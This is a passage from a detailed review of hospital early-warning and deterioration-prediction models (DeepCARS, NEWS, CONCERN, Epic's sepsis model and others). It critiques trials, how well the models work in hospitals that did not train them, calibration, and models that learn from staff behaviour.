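The main result is a 25 per cent fall in Code Blues, which are emergency calls to resuscitate a patient. This comes from a before-and-after comparison without a control hospital. Calls had already dropped from 262 in 2019 to 210 in 2021, before anyone had the software. The "after" year also includes January and February 2023, when the system was still running silently, and the first month of use.

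The other results are weaker. The fall in deaths between the two winters could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). The p-value of 0.03 for transfers matches a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement, and a two-sided test on the same rates gives about 0.06. The fall in long ward stays was statistically significant, but the change in long intensive care stays was not.

Staff did respond more often to high-risk patients. In the winter when the alarms were silent, 3.8 per cent of patients whose score first reached the high alarm level had a new oxygen order within two hours, compared with 17.7 per cent a year later. This is good evidence that staff noticed the alarms, but not that the oxygen helped.

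### The VITAL-MD trial

*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) is the protocol for VITAL-MD, a randomized trial of DeepCARS that has finished recruiting. The trial uses a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital starts with usual care and switches to DeepCARS at a randomly chosen time. Four university hospitals took part from April 2025 to March 2026, and each switched all its general wards together.

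| Order of switching | Months 0–2.4 | 2.4–4.8 | 4.8–7.2 | 7.2–9.6 | 9.6–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | Usual care | DeepCARS | DeepCARS | DeepCARS | DeepCARS |
| Second | Usual care | Usual care | DeepCARS | DeepCARS | DeepCARS |
| Third | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | DeepCARS | DeepCARS |
| Fourth | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | DeepCARS |

In the middle three periods, some hospitals have the system and others do not, so the researchers can separate its effect from changes that affect all the hospitals, such as a bad flu season. This was not possible in the before-and-after study in Jeonju. The software also calculates scores silently during usual care, so the same rule identifies high-risk patients in both phases, regardless of how staff respond.

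The primary outcome is cardiac arrest on a general ward among patients whose score passes the alert threshold at least once. Secondary outcomes include death in hospital, length of stay and the time from first alert to intensive care. Each hospital's threshold should produce about as many alerts as its existing system, and staff don't have to act on them. A benefit would therefore be evidence that more accurate alerts help even if their number doesn't increase, although the training staff received before the switch could also contribute.

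The planned sample is 7,002 high-risk patients from about 72,700 admissions, which should give the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in arrests from 6.7 to 4.0 per cent. The 6.7 per cent looks much too high. If a tenth of patients pass the threshold, as the protocol assumes, that rate would mean 6.7 arrests per 1,000 admissions among flagged patients alone. Inha, which is also in this trial, had 2.0 per 1,000 among all its patients in 2023. If the true rate among high-risk patients is the 2.07 per cent that Park and colleagues found under usual care, the chance of detecting a 40 per cent reduction falls to about one in three, and a non-significant result would be little evidence of whether the system works.

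Four hospitals is also a small number to randomize. They can switch in only 24 orders, so staffing problems at one hospital could distort the result. The protocol required hospitals that had never used DeepCARS, but Inha had taken part in both earlier studies. If its staff had already changed how they respond to deteriorating patients, the difference between its two phases would shrink.

Another weakness of this outcome is that arrests fall if more patients agree not to be resuscitated, even if patients are no less ill. In the four-hospital study, rapid response teams suggested do-not-resuscitate orders for 56 patients, more than the 50 who had an arrest. The death rate will help to show whether any fall in arrests comes from better treatment or from these orders.

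VUNO hosts the trial's database and employs the protocol's first author, Mincheol Kim, and at least two co-authors. Inha University Hospital sponsors the trial, an independent statistician does the analysis, and VUNO's staff cannot see outcomes until the final data are locked. The team was still cleaning the data in October 2026 and expects to submit the first results for publication in 2027.

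## Abu Dhabi and elsewhere: moving scores and models between hospitals

British doctors designed NEWS and tested it on British patients. NEWS had an AUROC of only 0.682 for predicting intensive care admission or death within 24 hours at Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi, a large hospital in the United Arab Emirates. In *Machine Learning Models Versus the National Early Warning Score System*, Lashen, St John and colleagues (2023) trained three models on the hospital's records, and the best reached 0.778. They concluded that a hospital would probably gain more from building its own model than from relying on one made elsewhere.

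The data came from 26,073 emergency admissions between April 2015 and August 2021. The researchers trained the models on a random 70 per cent of patients, tuned them on another 20 per cent and tested them on the rest. Every model used the seven measurements that NEWS uses, so the differences in the table come from how each method combines them.

| Method | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.778 | 0.244 |
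| Neural network | 0.756 | 0.222 |
| NEWS | 0.682 | 0.151 |
| Logistic regression | 0.654 | 0.169 |

A model has an advantage when it is tested on patients from the hospital whose data trained it. Here the training and test patients were on the same wards in the same years, and the same doctors decided who went to intensive care. Lashen and colleagues did not test a model from another hospital, so their results cannot show that a local model beats an imported one. If an imported gradient-boosted model had reached 0.76 in Abu Dhabi, most of the gain over NEWS would have come from the method and little from local training.

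Logistic regression had a lower AUROC than NEWS even though it was trained locally. It gives each measurement a single weight, so the predicted risk can only rise or only fall as the measurement goes up. Both low and high temperatures are dangerous, so a single weight fits temperature poorly. The regression gave it a weight of almost zero, although temperature was the most important input in the gradient-boosted model. NEWS accounts for the danger at both extremes by giving points for low and high temperatures.

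NEWS may also have done badly because of how the hospital recorded oxygen and how often it sent patients to intensive care. The researchers counted a patient as receiving oxygen only if the record showed an oxygen concentration above that of air, which was true of 2.2 per cent of observations. Oxygen contributed nothing to the best model's predictions, whereas at Yale New Haven the need for oxygen was eCART's most important input. The field was probably empty for many patients on oxygen, whose NEWS would then have been 2 points too low. Doctors in Abu Dhabi also sent far more patients to intensive care. Patients went there or died in 21.5 per cent of test admissions, compared with 4.6 per cent of ward stays at Yale New Haven.

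### Testing a model in a hospital that did not train it

A stronger design keeps at least one hospital out of the training data. Cheng, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Early prediction of in-hospital deterioration after emergency department admission*, trained models on 169,807 patients admitted to ordinary wards from the emergency departments of two large Taiwanese medical centres. The models predicted at admission whether a patient would have a cardiac arrest, go on a ventilator or move to intensive care within 48 hours. The researchers then tested the models on 54,515 patients at a smaller teaching hospital in Chiayi.

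When several hospitals supply data, researchers can test a model on each hospital in turn after training it on the others. Kobylarz, dos Santos and colleagues (2020), in *A Machine Learning Early Warning System*, did this with six Brazilian hospitals, using data from 121,089 hospital stays to predict death in hospital. Salehinejad, Meehan and colleagues (2023), in *Novel machine learning model to improve performance of an early warning system*, did the same with four sites of the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Their model uses the whole series of a patient's scores on Epic's Deterioration Index, instead of checking only whether a score has passed 60.

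In *Predicting Clinical Deterioration in Hospitals*, Jalali, Tang and colleagues (2021) trained a separate model for each of three hospitals, as Lashen and colleagues recommend, using about 200,000 admissions in all. They compared the models with a Spanish set of rules that raises an alert when any of five laboratory results is dangerously abnormal.

| Study | Model, training hospitals | Model, new hospital | Comparator, training hospitals | Comparator, new hospital |
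|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.82 | NEWS 0.71 | NEWS 0.67 |
| Kobylarz and colleagues | 0.961 | 0.949 | NEWS2 0.704 | NEWS2 0.704 |
| Salehinejad and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.91, 0.91, 0.95, 0.91 | Epic's index above 60: 0.57 | Not reported |
| Jalali and colleagues | 0.862, 0.873, 0.863 | Not tested | Laboratory rules: 0.676, 0.690, 0.566 | Not tested |

The Taiwanese comparison is the most informative because it gives a figure for NEWS in both places. XGBoost lost 0.05 in Chiayi. NEWS lost 0.04 even though it has no training data, so most of XGBoost's drop probably reflects patients who were harder to rank. XGBoost's lead over NEWS shrank only from 0.16 to 0.15. The simpler logistic regression lost slightly more, 0.06.

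The drop in Brazil was even smaller, but the test was easier than real use. The researchers took each patient's measurements from 12 to 36 hours before the outcome, which for survivors presumably means before discharge. The model therefore had to distinguish dying patients from patients who were nearly ready to go home. A live system cannot choose measurements this way, because the end of the stay is not yet known. The six hospitals also used the same alert platform, which made matching records much easier, and several authors worked for the company that sells it. NEWS2 was at a disadvantage because the data included children, for whom it is not meant, and lacked any record of consciousness.

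The Mayo study has the same problem, since each series of scores ended just before the event or at discharge. This may explain its implausibly high precision, which ranged from 75 to 97 per cent across sites. (The paper labels these figures as negative predictive values, but its other figures fit only if the two labels are swapped.) At Stanford, a score of 65 on Epic's index had a precision of 20 per cent.

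The Mayo and three-hospital studies used weak comparators, and their AUROC comparisons also need a correction. A yes-or-no rule has only one point on the ROC curve, so its AUROC is the average of its recall and specificity. At the first of Jalali's hospitals, the laboratory rules had a recall of 42.0 per cent and a specificity of 93.1 per cent, which average 0.676. The model's AUROC of 0.862 uses all its thresholds. At the same specificity as the rules, the model had a recall of 58.9 per cent, and the two average 0.76. The model is still clearly better than the rules, but by less than half the apparent margin.

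Models tested closer to live conditions have also performed fairly well in new hospitals. Churpek and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.807 and 0.872 for eCARTv5 in three health systems outside its training data, and HAVEN still outperformed NEWS when its developers moved it from Portsmouth to Oxford.

### Different patients

A score can perform differently in another hospital because the patients there are different. Cheng and colleagues point out that ambulance crews in Taiwan tend to take the sickest patients to the large medical centres, and that the regional hospital may transfer its own severe cases to them. In Chiayi, 1.5 per cent of patients deteriorated, compared with 2.2 per cent in the original test set. When fewer of the patients who deteriorate are obviously ill, deterioration is harder to predict with any method that relies mainly on vital signs.

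In *Prospective external validation of a deep-learning-based early-warning system* (2025), Sim, Cho and colleagues silently ran a version of VitalCare trained on data from one Seoul hospital at a university hospital outside the city. Patients differed widely between departments. In internal medicine, their median age was 70 and 9.5 per cent deteriorated, compared with a median age of 41 and a rate of 0.26 per cent in obstetrics and gynaecology.

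| Patients | VitalCare AUROC | NEWS AUROC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal medicine | 0.852 | 0.762 | 0.090 |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 0.964 | 0.928 | 0.036 |
| Both departments together | 0.918 | 0.797 | 0.121 |

VitalCare's lead over NEWS is larger for the combined group than in either department, probably because the model uses age and NEWS does not. The model gains from correctly ranking a typical 70-year-old medical patient above a typical 41-year-old gynaecology patient, but staff on either ward would learn nothing from that ranking. A hospital with only medical wards would probably see a lead closer to 0.09.

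Excluding patients with do-not-resuscitate orders made an even bigger difference. VitalCare's AUROC fell to 0.862 and its AUPRC fell from 0.352 to 0.032, while the AUPRC of NEWS fell from 0.124 to 0.026. Part of the fall in AUPRC is automatic because events became rarer, but VitalCare's large lead over NEWS on that measure almost disappeared. A hospital that cares for most of its dying patients elsewhere would therefore benefit much less from the model than expected from the headline figures.

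### Different measurement habits

Nurses take readings more often from patients they are worried about, so a model can learn to predict deterioration from the timing of readings. That pattern may not hold in another hospital. Suppose nurses in one hospital take hourly readings only from patients who look ill, while nurses in another take them from everyone after surgery. A model trained in the first hospital would overestimate the risk for routine surgical patients in the second.

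Pike (2026) tested this directly in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, although only with intensive care patients, whom staff measure far more often than ward patients. The models used data from the first 48 hours in intensive care to predict death in hospital. Pike trained them on 7,762 patients from one institution, then tested them on later patients there and on 43,878 patients in 204 other hospitals.

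| Inputs | AUROC, same institution, later years | AUROC, 204 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly the latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Plus trends, extremes and variability | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Plus timing and frequency of measurements | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends improved predictions everywhere. Information about when and how often staff measured patients helped at the original institution but not elsewhere. When Pike gave each hospital equal weight, this information made predictions slightly worse on average. Models that used the timing of measurements also declined most in performance when Pike deleted the last 12 hours of readings, as might happen if staff entered observations late.

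When Pike trained on the 200-odd hospitals instead, timing improved predictions both in hospitals outside the training data and at the original institution, even with only 7,762 training patients. The variety of hospitals in the training data therefore seems to matter more than the number of patients, at least for this kind of input. Ward models could have the same weakness. DeepCARS, for example, uses the time of every measurement, and its developers trained it on only two hospitals.

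### Missing fields and different codes

A model needs the same information in the same form wherever it runs. Staff at the Korean hospital recorded consciousness only in intensive care, so Sim and colleagues entered every ward patient as fully awake for both VitalCare and NEWS. Drowsy patients therefore got none of the 3 points NEWS would usually give them. VitalCare was built to work without this input, so the missing data probably hurt the performance of NEWS more.

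Hospitals can record the same thing under different codes. Jalali and colleagues had to match up the ward names of their three hospitals before training a combined model, and Pike dropped the usual coma score because its coding differed too much between the two databases. Differences in vocabulary cause a similar problem for models that use doctors' notes. Churpek (2025), in *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, trained such models in Chicago and tested them in Wisconsin, and could use only the medical terms in the Wisconsin notes that had also appeared in Chicago.

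### Different intensive care admissions

If a model predicts transfer to intensive care, the hospital's policy for admitting patients there affects which predictions count as correct, as HAVEN's results at the Oxford cancer and transplant hospital showed.

One of the three hospitals that Jalali and colleagues studied sent a larger share of its patients to intensive care, and sent them sooner. The laboratory rules caught only 21.6 per cent of transfers there, against 42.0 and 47.3 per cent at the other two, with about the same specificity. The median warning time was 0.3 days, compared with more than 2 days at the others. Presumably doctors were moving many patients before their blood results became dangerous. When the researchers left out transfers in the first 24 hours after admission, the median warning time at this hospital rose to 1.5 days.

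*Prioritising deteriorating patients using time-to-event analysis* (Blythe, Parsons and colleagues, 2024) covers five Australian hospitals, two of which had no intensive care unit. It uses death in hospital as the outcome, which means the same thing everywhere, although hospitals differ in how many dying patients they send home or to a hospice.

### Ranking, calibration and thresholds

A model moved to a new hospital can still rank patients well but estimate their risks inaccurately. Blythe and colleagues trained a Cox model, the type the Wigan team used, on four hospitals at a time and tested it on the fifth. The hospitals ranged from a rural one with 28 beds to an academic centre with 1,038. The average AUROC for death within 24 hours was 0.96, which is high partly because deaths are easier to predict than transfers. But the model generally overestimated the risk, by different amounts in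 different hospitals.

The Taiwanese study has a less obvious example. Cheng and colleagues report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 for an event and 0 for no event. Lower is better. XGBoost scored 0.0184 at the original hospitals and 0.0154 in Chiayi, but Brier scores fall automatically when events become rarer, as they were in Chiayi. Giving every patient there the same risk, the 2.5 per cent average of the training data, would have scored 0.0148. The model's individual risks were therefore less accurate than a single number for everyone, even though it ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.82. Predicting a risk of zero for everyone would have scored 0.0149, so at least some of the model's risks must have been too high. Cheng and colleagues describe its calibration curve as close to ideal, but a plot can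 easily hide this kind of error when nearly all patients are at low risk.

A model's alerts can be correct more often in one hospital than in another, even if its recall and specificity are the same in both. VitalCare had a recall of 65.8 per cent and a specificity of 94.3 per cent at a cut-off of 30 in the Korean test. If two hospitals got those same figures, but a deterioration followed 1 per cent of observations in one and 3 per cent in the other, about 10 per cent of alerts would be correct in the first hospital and about 26 per cent in the second.

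| Per 10,000 observations | 1% followed by an event | 3% followed by an event |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 100 | 300 |
| True alerts | 66 | 197 |
| False alerts | 564 | 553 |
| Precision | 10% | 26% |
| Alerts per true one | 9.6 | 3.8 |

Staff would do almost as much unnecessary work in both hospitals but find three times as many deteriorating patients in the second. If both hospitals were willing to answer five alerts for each true alert, the second could keep the cut-off of 30 and the first would need a higher cut-off. In the Korean test, events followed about 0.7 per cent of observations, and staff would have had to answer 14 alerts for each true alert.

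Blythe and colleagues suggest avoiding thresholds. The idea came from junior doctors who covered many unfamiliar patients at night and received more alerts than they could answer. The software would list patients in order of risk, and the doctor would work down from the top as time allowed. This needs only a good ranking, so poor calibration does no harm. But someone is always at the top, even when nobody is deteriorating, and a nurse cannot tell from the list when to wake a senior doctor. A hospital that wants to send a team automatically still needs a threshold.

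### Recalibrating and retraining

The simplest remedy is to keep the model and choose a new alert threshold from the hospital's own data. This is enough if the hospital uses the score only to trigger alerts. If staff also see the predicted risks, the hospital needs to recalibrate them.

The simplest recalibration changes only the model's constant, as the correction for undersampled training data does. Suppose developers train a model on data where 3 per cent of observations preceded an event, then move it to a hospital where 1 per cent do, with no other difference between the patients. The odds of an event in the new hospital are 0.327 times the old ones, so subtracting 1.12 from the constant corrects every prediction. A predicted risk of 20 per cent becomes 7.5 per cent. Without the correction, an alarm set at 10 per cent would go off at a true risk of 3.5 per cent. Raising the alarm threshold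 to 25 per cent on the uncorrected predictions would give the same alerts as correcting them and keeping the threshold at 10 per cent.

Sometimes a model is also too confident, so its high predicted risks are too high and its low ones too low. Statisticians then multiply *z*, the number that the model converts into a risk, by a fitted slope and adjust the constant. Neither correction changes the order of the patients or raises the AUROC. A model that has learned a misleading pattern in measurement times, or that lacks an important input, will still rank the same patients wrongly. In Pike's experiments, recalibration repaired most of the damage when half of the measurements were missing, but not when all those from the last 12 hours were missing.

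Retraining changes a model's weights. It can start from scratch or from the imported model, and researchers call the second approach transfer learning. Recent tests mostly come from emergency departments and intensive care. *Development and validation of a transformer model-based early warning score* (2025) tested a neural network for emergency patients on American records outside its training data. The table gives the AUROCs for predicting admission to intensive care.

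| | Vital signs only | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Imported model, unchanged | 0.815 | 0.777 |
| After retraining on 1% of the local data | 0.846 | 0.851 |

MEWS reached 0.688. The model version with more inputs at first did worse than the simpler version, probably because the extra inputs differed more between the two settings than vital signs did. After retraining on a small amount of local data, it performed as well as the simpler version. A hospital that cannot retrain a model might therefore do better with one that uses fewer inputs.

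Transfer can also fail completely. In *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (2026), an American intensive care model had an AUROC of 0.489 on patients in Amsterdam, no better than chance. After retraining on local data, it reached 0.974 for predictions close to the outcome. Differences between American and Dutch patients are probably too small to explain the failure, so a mismatch in how the two databases store measurements is a more likely cause. A hospital should run an imported model silently before anyone relies on it, partly to catch errors of this kind.

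### One shared model or one for each hospital

*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026) made the comparison missing from the Abu Dhabi study, again in intensive care. It compared locally trained models with models imported from another hospital, in both directions. The imported models' AUROCs for predicting death were about 0.06 to 0.11 lower. This supports Lashen and colleagues, but each imported model was trained at a single hospital, which is the weakest kind of import.

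The case for a shared model is stronger when it is trained on data from many hospitals. Jalali and colleagues also tried one model for all three of their hospitals and found that it performed only modestly worse than the separate models, though they give no figures. During the COVID-19 pandemic, *Development and validation of the ISARIC 4C Deterioration model* described an 11-input model for patients in 260 British hospitals. Its ranking of patients by risk, calibration and net benefit were consistent across National Health Service regions, including London, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. That model covered one disease in one health service and made its prediction at admission, so equally stable results would be harder to achieve for all ward patients.

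Many hospitals are also too small to train a model. Blythe and colleagues calculated that their 35-parameter model needed data on at least 190 deaths. Their rural hospital recorded 22 in two years, so collecting enough data would take about 17 years, during which its practices would change many times. *Development and validation of random-forest based federated ensemble learning algorithms* (2026) reports on models that predicted delirium in 11 Austrian hospitals. Models trained on one hospital's data had AUROCs from 0.633 to 0.829, with higher values for larger hospitals. A model trained on all the data reached 0.855.

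Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from pooling patient records. In federated learning, each hospital trains a model on its own patients and shares only the model, and a central program combines the models. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) tested this with 17,022 patients in 21 Brazilian hospitals. Compared with models trained only on one hospital's data, federated learning raised the average AUROC by 0.06 for a neural network and 0.05 for a random forest, but by only 0.002 for logistic regression. Most of the substantial gains were in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients.

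Sharing models also saves money. Jalali and colleagues, two of whom worked for the technology company Hitachi, argue that preparing the data for a separate model in every hospital would be expensive enough to put hospitals off. Each local model would also need its own validation, and most hospitals have too few deteriorations to do that well. Most hospitals would probably do better with a model trained on data from many others, with a locally chosen threshold and recalibrated risks. Large hospitals could then retrain it on their own patients and keep the new version only if it does better on later admissions not used to train either version.

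## Nursing records and pages: models that learn from what staff do

Nurses check patients more often when they are worried, which is probably why measurement times improved Pike's predictions at the institution that trained the models. Health records therefore reflect both the patient's condition and what staff suspect about it. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, give the example of white blood cell counts. On average, patients with an abnormal count are more likely to survive three years than patients whose count was normal but came from a test at an unusual hour, so a doctor's decision to order a test in the middle of the night can be more informative than the result.

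To see how much can be predicted from such decisions, the team trained neural networks on billing records from 42.9 million stays in 973 American hospitals. The records list the tests, scans and drugs that staff ordered on the day of admission, but no results or vital signs. From these orders and basic details such as age, the networks predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89. A published model that used full health records from two hospitals reached 0.95. For predicting stays of a week or more, the figures were 0.82 and 0.86. The patients differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of a model's accuracy can come from data on what doctors do.

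Many deterioration models use signals of staff behaviour. eCART uses the amount of oxygen a patient receives, which staff decide, and DeepCARS uses the time of every measurement. Two other models rely almost entirely on such signals.

### CONCERN: scoring the pattern of nursing records

Researchers at Columbia University in New York and Mass General Brigham in Boston built CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses). It counts entries and ignores their values, so a pulse of 80 counts the same as a pulse of 130. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that tracks 15 nursing actions, such as measuring a vital sign, adding a comment to it, giving an as-needed drug or withholding a scheduled one. This version counts each action separately at common and uncommon times.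 It also uses the date and time and 21 topics from nursing notes, such as chest pain or general concern.

Rossetti's *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (2024), the supplement to the published trial of CONCERN, explains why these actions matter. A nurse might measure vital signs every two hours when ward policy requires them every six, or withhold metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's pulse, usually about 90, is about 60. NEWS gives no points for a pulse of 60. Comments beside oxygen readings are another strong signal, because nurses often write them when they repeatedly increase the oxygen to keep saturation normal. NEWS records only whether a patient is receiving oxygen, not how much.

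Every hour, CONCERN rates the patient's risk as green, yellow or red and shows the colour as an icon on the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. The 2021 analysis put CONCERN, MEWS and NEWS into one Cox model. A red CONCERN score had a hazard ratio for deterioration of 6.7, compared with 1.7 for a high MEWS and 1.6 for a high NEWS. Deterioration included death, cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care, sepsis and calls to the rapid response team.

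The developers also say that CONCERN predicts deterioration 42 hours earlier than other scores. The figure comes from a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of patients with a given score among those who deteriorate *h* hours later / share among those who do not

A red CONCERN score 48 hours before an event had about the same ratio as a high MEWS or NEWS 6 hours before one. This does not mean that CONCERN flagged the same patients 42 hours sooner, because two scores can have the same ratio and flag very different shares of patients. For example, suppose 5 per cent of patients have a red CONCERN score 48 hours before an event, compared with 0.5 per cent of other patients, and 30 per cent have a NEWS of 7 or more 6 hours before an event, compared with 3 per cent of others. Both ratios are 10, but CONCERN would have missed 19 out of 20 patients at 48 hours.

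Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* (2025) nevertheless lists detection "nearly two days earlier than traditional methods" among the trial's findings. The trial's preprint cites the 2021 analysis as the source of the 42-hour figure. That analysis used version 2.0 of the model, but the trial used version 1.5, according to its supplement, so the figure may not apply to the score the trial tested.

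### Vanderbilt: predicting from messages to doctors

Nurses at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee contact doctors mainly by sending short text messages to their pagers. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages* used 1.87 million of these messages from 136,778 hospital stays between 2018 and 2020. One message asked a doctor to come and see a patient with tremors all over the body, and another reported a blood pressure of 90/63. A language model turned each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A recurrent neural network then processed these lists in order, along with the time of each message, to estimate the risk of a rapid response call, a cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. One of these events happened in 4.5 per cent of stays.

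The researchers withheld the last 3, 6 or 12 hours of data before each event from the model, so it had to predict the event at least that far ahead. They compared it with each patient's highest score up to the same time on Epic's index, NEWS and MEWS.

| Method and threshold | AUROC, 3 hours ahead | 6 hours | 12 hours | Recall, 6 hours | Precision, 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages model | 0.866 | 0.856 | 0.816 | 59.0% | 19.3% |
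| Epic's index, 60 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.782 | 50.5% | 14.1% |
| NEWS, 7 | 0.670 | 0.655 | 0.650 | 67.3% | 6.4% |
| MEWS, 5 | 0.655 | 0.640 | 0.635 | 42.2% | 8.4% |

The thresholds give different recalls, but the paper lists other thresholds for the pages model that allow a fairer comparison. At 6 hours, the pages model can reach the same recall as NEWS with a precision of 15.1 per cent, more than twice that of NEWS.

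The paper also reports a higher AUPRC for NEWS than for the pages model (0.386 and 0.352 at 3 hours), but this is probably an artefact. The NEWS figure matches the area under straight lines drawn from a precision of 100 per cent at zero recall, through the single point for a threshold of 7, to a precision equal to the event rate at full recall. These lines almost certainly overstate the precision of NEWS at thresholds above 7.

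Two features of the design make the pages model's lead look larger than it would be in practice. First, the messages stopped hours before the event for patients who deteriorated, but continued until discharge for everyone else. The model would therefore be able to identify safe patients from messages about prescriptions or transport home, an advantage that the Brazilian and Mayo Clinic models also had. Second, a NEWS of 7 flagged 45 per cent of the stays without an event, while at Yale New Haven it flagged 14 per cent of all stays. This gap suggests that the two studies calculated NEWS differently, which makes the score's low AUROC at Vanderbilt a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

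The outcome also favours a model that reads messages, because most of the events were calls to the rapid response team, and the nurse who pages a doctor about a patient may later make the call. For cardiac arrests, which depend less on a decision by staff, the early warning scores did better than the pages model. The Vanderbilt researchers say they cannot tell whether the model finds new problems or ones the team already knows about.

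### The CONCERN trial

CONCERN is one of the few deterioration models tested in a randomized trial. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues released the preprint, *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, in June 2024, and *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025. The researchers randomized 74 wards and intensive care units in four hospitals, two in each of two health systems. Staff in 37 units could see the CONCERN icon, while the other 37 units continued with usual care. All units kept their existing rules for calling for help. Each health system took part for a year, one from October 2020 and the other from October 2021.

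The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays of more than 24 hours. It excluded patients in palliative care and those with a do-not-resuscitate or do-not-intubate order that came before any of the trial's events.

| First event in the stay | CONCERN units | Usual care | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 | 128 | 0.84 (0.66–1.08) |
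| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86–0.99) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |
| None, discharged alive | 30,754 | 25,521 | |
| All stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | |

The risk of death was 36 per cent lower in the CONCERN units, and the risk of transfer to intensive care was 25 per cent higher. Patients there stayed an average of 6.6 days, compared with 7.2 under usual care, a reduction of 8.6 per cent, although the preprint's summary gives 11.2 per cent.

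The main results were the same in the preprint and the published paper. NEJM Journal Watch gives the published death rates as 0.55 and 0.95 per cent, which match the preprint's counts, and calculates that one death was prevented for every 250 patients. The two versions differ on how the design developed. According to the preprint, the team had planned a comparison over time with non-equivalent control groups but switched to randomizing units shortly before the trial. According to the published supplement, the randomized design stayed the same and only the analysis plan changed. The protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, mentions both randomization and a comparison over time. Its stated aim does not include sepsis, one of the trial's outcomes.

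More importantly, the five categories in the table add up exactly to the number of stays in each group, so each patient appears only once, under the first event. A patient who developed sepsis and later died counts under sepsis. The 181 and 265 deaths therefore include only patients with no earlier sepsis, arrest or unplanned transfer, and the trial's effect on all deaths in hospital could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest.

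The additional transfers could have removed some deaths from the count. At the usual-care rates, the CONCERN group would have had about 447 transfers and 314 deaths, so it had about 58 more transfers and 133 fewer deaths than expected. Even if all 58 additional patients later died in intensive care, they would explain less than half of the difference in deaths. The exclusions could also have contributed. If a red icon led doctors to discuss limits on treatment earlier, more dying patients in the CONCERN units would have had an order against resuscitation and been excluded from the analysis.

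The confidence interval for the death result, 0.53 to 0.78, is probably too narrow. Patients in one unit share staff and habits, so 446 deaths in 74 units carry less information than 446 unrelated deaths. Adjusting for units should therefore have widened the interval, but it made almost no difference, and the published interval matches what 446 unrelated deaths would give. By chance, the usual-care group also had more intensive care units (12, compared with 9 in the CONCERN group) and patients with slightly more long-term illness. The researchers adjusted for both.

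### The objection that models repeat what staff already know

The patient records reviewed in Minnesota suggested that many correct alerts give staff no new information, and models that learn from staff behaviour are especially prone to this. Suppose a nurse becomes worried at 2 p.m. and starts hourly checks, a doctor orders blood tests at 3 p.m., and the patient goes to intensive care at 8 p.m. If a model raises an alert at 4 p.m. because of the extra checks and tests, the alert counts as a correct prediction made four hours ahead.

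Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, separate this problem from ordinary data leakage, in which a model uses information that did not yet exist at the time of the prediction, such as a discharge code. The 3 p.m. order was already in the record at 4 p.m., so using it is not leakage, and checks for leakage will not find it. But if a hospital expects the model to work before anyone has become suspicious, the signals the model relies on will be missing. They will also be missing, or mean something else, in a hospital with different measurement habits.

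The outcome a model predicts can also depend on staff judgement. The CONCERN trial's definition of sepsis requires that a doctor has ordered cultures and antibiotics. A model that detects a doctor's suspicion of infection will predict sepsis well partly because the definition depends on that suspicion.

### Sepsis models before treatment began

Researchers have tested the objection most directly on sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied an early version of Epic's sepsis model in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They used data from 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9 per cent of which involved sepsis, and took each patient's highest score up to each of three moments. The last column shows results for a simpler model of their own, which used vital signs, nursing scores,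 patient characteristics and past visits but no orders from doctors.

| Scores counted | Epic's model: AUROC | Recall | Precision | Simpler model: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | Not reported |
| Until the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | 0.60 |
| Until the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | 0.51 |

In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, the first sign of treatment (an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test) came before the patient met the definition of sepsis. Before that order, Epic's model ranked patients no better than chance.

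The model's use of doctors' decisions accounts for only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. An earlier cut-off gives any model less data and a harder forecast, and the simpler model's performance also fell, by 0.09. The 0.06 difference between the two falls is a better, though still rough, guide to how much Epic's model depended on treatment.

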